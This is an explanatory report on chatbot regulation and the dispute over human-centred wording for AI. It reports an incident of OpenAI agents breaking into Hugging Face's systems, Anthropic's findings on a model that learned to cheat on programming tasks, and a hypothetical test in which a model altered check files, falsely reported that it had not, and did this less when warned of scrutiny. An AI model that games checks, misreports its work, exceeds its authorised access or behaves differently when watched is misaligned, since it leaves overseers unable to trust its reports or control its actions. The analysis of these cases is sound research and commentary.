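California Legislature's *CA SB243*, passed in 2025, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to state clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, during long conversations, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, as well as some video-game characters. New York already required a three-hour reminder, which WSHU (2025) describes as applying to users generally.

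A second California law, signed in September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy. Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that California also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour. California relies more on testing and supervision than New York, which lists what a chatbot may not do.

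China's measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Customer service, education and work assistants are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or control users psychologically. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user seems to be becoming dependent. They must also issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

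The measures also prohibit excessive flattery that fosters dependence and damages users' real relationships, and emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. These are the fifth and sixth banned activities listed in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026). The first item on the list is generating content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state, so the rules extend political censorship as well as protecting lonely users. For minors, they ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

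Chinese companies reacted before the rules took effect. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling the customised humanlike characters in their Doubao and Qwen apps.

The EU requires less. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt. The law firm ZwillGen compares California's disclosure duty to the EU's and to similar rules in Colorado, Utah and Maine. A disclosure rule alone doesn't stop a chatbot from generating messages such as "I miss you".

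### What the chatbot laws leave alone

All these laws regulate what a system produces or how a company designs it, not how people describe it. A New York newspaper can report that a chatbot loves its users, but the chatbot's operator could face a penalty if the chatbot generated the same statement for a child. This focus fits the experiments, in which changing a chatbot's replies affected people much more than changing articles about AI did.

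Reminders correct only the belief that the user is talking to a human, and Williams and Tobin-Miyaji accept that most adults already know they aren't. The campaign group Common Sense Media supported New York's law for a different reason. Its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) warns that children who start by using a chatbot for schoolwork may come to treat its replies as advice from a trusted friend. A child can do that while knowing that the chatbot is a program. The Character.AI app used by Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager whose mother sued its maker, displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. Setzer's death can't show how often such notices fail, but it shows that a notice may not be enough.

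New York's approach is to remove the phrases that make a chatbot seem like a friend. But a chatbot can still seem warm without them, because it can be patient, attentive and available at any hour even if it never claims to have feelings.

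## What should be said instead, and what is lost?

Legislators let writers describe AI however they like, so advice on wording has come from researchers and editors. In 2026 that advice led to a public quarrel over whether avoiding human-centred words makes descriptions of AI systems more accurate or hides what the systems do.

### A replacement vocabulary

The fullest set of replacements comes from a 2026 paper in *First Monday* on how scientists, journalists and companies write about AI. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus argument, and Nanna Inie, who led the experiment with advertisements for imaginary products, wrote it with Zukerman. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists the paper's eight categories of human-centred wording, twice as many as in Inie's earlier study. The four new categories are products of cognition ("skills"), emotion ("struggling"), human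 roles ("tutor"), and names and pronouns.

Bender and Inie (2026) turned the paper into a guide for general readers, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, presenting people as the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors that credit software with thought. The table gives some of their substitutions, the last two taken from Glessmer's summary.

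| Category | Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| Cognition | hallucination | undesirable output |
| Cognition | goal | success condition |
| Communication | prompt | text input |
| Communication | chatbot | conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Agency | AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
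| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

The best of these replacements improve on the originals. A newcomer can tell from "automatic transcription" what the software is for, and "the students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and doesn't imply that the students benefited. The replacement for "consumes data" is less successful because it leaves out who uses the data. "Engineers use data to set the model's weights" would follow Bender and Inie's own advice better.

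The term "undesirable output" loses information because it covers an invented court case, an insult and a badly formatted table alike, and a lawyer needs to know which of these to look for. Bender and Inie reply that a language model generates wanted and unwanted text in the same way, so only the people reading it can tell them apart. That is a good reason to check everything, but "false citation" fits their view equally well and is much clearer. Bender and Inie aren't alone in disliking the word "hallucinate". In August 2026 somebody asked the Associated Press to ban it as inaccurate and "industry-friendly", according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026).

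The replacement for "AI agent" isn't neutral either. Bender and Inie like it partly for its ugly acronym, and they invite better suggestions. The word "unverified" in it also stops being accurate once somebody has checked the software's work. Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. This term still conveys that the software acts without step-by-step instructions, which is what a buyer or regulator most needs to know.

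Bender and Inie also prefer to say that a chatbot is "good for" a task rather than "good at" it. In Tech Policy Press they explain that "good at" suggests skill, whereas "good for" directs attention to who is using the system and why. But the two phrases mean different things, and sometimes only "good at" has the intended meaning. For example, a safety tester has to find out whether a model is good at breaking into computers, even if nobody should ever use it for that.

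They offer no replacements for words about emotion because they think no accurate ones exist. They warn that such words are easy to use without noticing, as in writing that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that a user had to "coax" an answer out of it.

Bender and Inie admit that some of their rephrasings are clunky and longer than the originals, but they think people benefit from stopping to consider what the software does. Swapping a verb adds no length, as when Inie and colleagues changed "digest" to "process" in one of their advertisements. Rephrasings get longer when they add people, quantities and conditions, and these details are usually worth including.

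Since the experiment with those advertisements found no overall effect on trust, the main reason to adopt the new vocabulary is accuracy. The vocabulary will also be hard to spread because, as Guillaud (2026) points out in *Désanthropomorphiser l’IA*, the substitutes go against established habits of language and culture. Guillaud also asks whether the machines could stop presenting themselves as people. That would require companies to change their products' humanlike output, which a style guide doesn't control.

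### The Associated Press and its critics

Many newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, which added guidance on AI in 2023. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, summarises it as advice to avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that their builders have biases and aims of their own. A post from the stylebook's X account on 23 September 2026 was blunter: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

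*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects objections from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AI systems clearly think and understand, and that a definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes something that can solve a Millennium Prize problem on its own. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. He argued that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish these uses from literal ones.

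Shevlin's comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone who reads the review knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, but someone who reads that a chatbot "wants" something may not know how literally to take it. Dean Ball's point is stronger but covers only part of the AP's sentence. A proof is good evidence that a system understands mathematics in the functional sense, but no evidence that it feels anything. The AP put four verbs in one sentence, although the case for them differs widely.

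A blunt rule does have an advantage for newspapers, because editors can apply it on deadline without studying philosophy. The AP could have kept the rule and dropped the disputed reason for it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the AP also wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. That advice doesn't depend on the disputed reason, and a reporter could follow it and still write "understands".

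The *Review*'s columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, supports the AP with a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by entering a last name and room number. Nobody would say the child had "gone wild" or "escaped containment", she argues, so nobody should say it about software. The story is a reason to avoid melodrama but not mental verbs in general, since Navaroli also writes that the child "figured out" how to connect.

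### The argument over "civilizations"

By then the argument had been running for a month. In the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account for general readers, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), on 29 August and recorded it as a video two days later. He told the story as a history of three successive agent "civilizations" and called two important agents Philip and Alexander.

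*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his argument. Seth objected to passages in which agents became "giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" something, died, or probably felt that a week had passed. He argued that such wording distracts attention from OpenAI's lax testing and containment, leads people to misunderstand why the agents did what they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

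Patel replied in an addendum quoted in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026). He wrote that if an alien species behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. He saw no value in refusing to use "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that makes no sense without it.

That reply defends only some of the words Seth had criticised. "Wanted" and "assumed" help a reader follow what the agents did next, which is how Dennett's intentional stance is supposed to work. "Giddy" and a week that "felt" long describe experiences, and readers could predict the agents' behaviour just as well without them. "Civilization" is partly useful because it conveys that many agents cooperated, but "group" conveys that too, without suggesting a culture or a population that could be wronged.

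Seth's own wording can mislead as well. He wrote that agents are lines of code and do what the code tells them, as water finds its way down a slope. Calling agents code suggests that a programmer wrote their behaviour and could delete it, but that behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote. Water also never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley beyond it, so someone who pictured water would underestimate a coding agent, which may take apart a working program because a later step needs a different structure.

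Other critics focused on blame. The economist Christian Catalini argued that the agents had not wanted to escape or sacrifice themselves, and that readers should look at the incentives for AI companies to put speed ahead of security. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that calling an AI human-like does not absolve the company that made it. The experiments on blame mostly support Goedecke, since people who blamed the software more did not reliably blame the company less. Catalini is still right that a story told entirely from the agents' side can leave out what OpenAI's staff did and failed to do.

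Some people in the industry think avoiding human terms is the greater danger. Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. An OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon argued that imagining "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than the alternative. Shevlin's colleague at Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had urged AI safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. Hurley uses the disagreement between Shevlin and Kasirzadeh to reject the idea that people's views follow their employer's culture, and finds nothing else that predicts which side someone will take.

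In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, published in the *New York Times* on 1 October, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby (2026) objects to researchers describing models as cheats and wrongdoers. He accepts that some anthropomorphism is harmless, such as saying that a dog loves its owner or asking Claude "Can you make a workout plan for me?" But he argues that the researchers' language spreads into headlines and policy recommendations, feeds panic about out-of-control AI and makes rational regulation harder. Davis similarly argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms in news reports exaggerate the threat.

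The evidence for this is weak. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, articles about the dangers of AI changed readers' opinions, but changing the wording while keeping the content the same made little or no difference. Weatherby himself mentions that AI models keep doing things that might count as crimes if people did them. A report that one company's software broke into another company's computers is alarming even without human-centred wording.

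His main example also shows what human comparisons can contribute. Anthropic's researchers had compared a model to Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to live up to it. They had found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This is easier to explain if the model had been picking up a character than if training simply strengthens bad habits, since a person who bluffs at poker doesn't come to think of themselves as a liar. Researchers can use the comparison to look for a remedy without assuming that the model has a soul.

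### One report, three versions

An example makes the choice easier to judge. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

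"Deception" could cover many kinds of behaviour, so suppose, purely for illustration, that one test went as follows. Testers gave the model a faulty program to repair and told it not to alter the files used to check the repair. Sometimes it altered one anyway, and its final message stated that it had not. Here are three ways to describe the result:

- **Human-centred:** "The model deceived its testers. It broke the rules and lied about it because it did not want them to find out."
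- **Mechanical:** "The program calculated a probability for each possible next token, selected one, added it to the text and repeated these steps. The resulting text included a command that changed a test file and a report stating that no test file had changed."
- **Behavioural:** "OpenAI's testers asked the model to repair a program without changing the tests. In 12 of 200 runs, it changed a test and reported that it had not. When the instructions warned that someone would check the test files, it did this in 1 of 200 runs."

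A reader of the human-centred version could predict that the model will break other rules when it is unlikely to be caught, and that it will behave better under supervision. The invented figures support the second prediction. If the warning had made no difference, each of the 13 false reports would have been about equally likely to come from either set of runs, and the chance of at most one coming from the warned runs would have been 14/8,192, or about 0.2%.

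The mechanical version predicts almost nothing, because its first sentence is equally true of a model that repairs the program honestly. The behavioural version supports a precise forecast for similar tests, about 6% without a warning and far less with one. But readers can't use it to predict how the model will behave when it prepares a tax return. To extend the result to new tasks, they need a general idea such as "the model tends to conceal rule-breaking when nobody is likely to check", which is close to the functional sense of "deceives".

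None of the three versions makes it clear who is responsible. The human-centred one mentions only the model and its testers. The mechanical one removes the mental verbs but still mentions neither the company nor any people. The behavioural one names OpenAI's testers but not the people who chose the training tasks. Adding one sentence could fix any of them: "OpenAI trained the model, found the problem and postponed the release." Leaving the company out would hide both what it did right and what it did wrong.

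Each version can also mislead readers. Someone who reads that the model "did not want them to find out" may imagine fear, malice or a plan that continues after the test. Bender and Inie object that "lied" implies an ability to understand communication, a desire to take part in it and a choice about how to do so. The mechanical version may suggest a random slip, like a typing error. Readers of the behavioural version may assume that the rate in ordinary use is also 6%, or that adding a warning solves the problem, when the result may show only that the model behaves differently when warned of a check.

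The behavioural version is 47 words long, compared with 22 for the human-centred one, and is too long for a headline. "OpenAI shelves model that gave testers false reports" would fit, but it leaves out the effect of the warning. The behavioural version also keeps "asked" and "reported", which Bender and Inie would replace with words such as "input" and "output". Those replacements would make it clumsier without adding information.

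Playing the behaviour down is a more serious risk than clumsiness. "Undesirable output in 6% of runs" and "model errors", the phrase Bender and Inie prefer to "model mistakes", are both accurate descriptions of this test, but they leave out the fact that the false reports almost stopped when the model had been told to expect a check. A regulator who read only those phrases might treat the problem as ordinary quality control. Companies have as much reason to use bland language when they report a model's failures as they have to use inflated language when they advertise its abilities.

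### Choosing words by purpose

A workable rule is to choose words according to what the reader needs to know. Readers of a contract, a law or an accident report need to know who is accountable for what, so when a company or person did something that mattered, they should be the subject of the sentence. People who use or supervise a system need to know what it does, how often and under what conditions. A mental verb can summarise that pattern if the writer can say what observation would show the claim to be wrong. For example, "The model deceives testers when it doesn't expect a check" is acceptable because a few hundred more runs could refute it.

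Engineers who want to change a system need mechanical terms, such as the names of training tasks or measurable internal patterns. Words for feelings need the most care. Nobody has the evidence needed to support "the chatbot is sorry", so "the chatbot generated an apology" is the safer wording. These distinctions matter little in casual conversation, and someone who tells a friend that ChatGPT "thinks it's Tuesday" doesn't need to rephrase it.

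Much of this rule rests on reasoning rather than experiments. The wording experiments measured trust, opinions and blame, but none tested whether a behavioural description helps people predict what a system will do. To find out, researchers could write the three versions above about a real test and give each version to a different group. Each group would then estimate how often the model misbehaved in a second test whose result the researchers already knew. The most useful description would be the one whose readers made the smallest errors.

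There is only weak evidence that naming the company responsible changes whom readers blame, though it makes a report more complete whatever they conclude. There is no direct evidence that avoiding "feels" in print stops people from becoming attached to chatbots or supporting rights for them. Nobody has tested whether bland wording leads officials to underestimate a dangerous system. Shevlin and Roon's side of the argument depends on the claim that it does, as much as Weatherby's depends on the claim that vivid wording makes officials panic.
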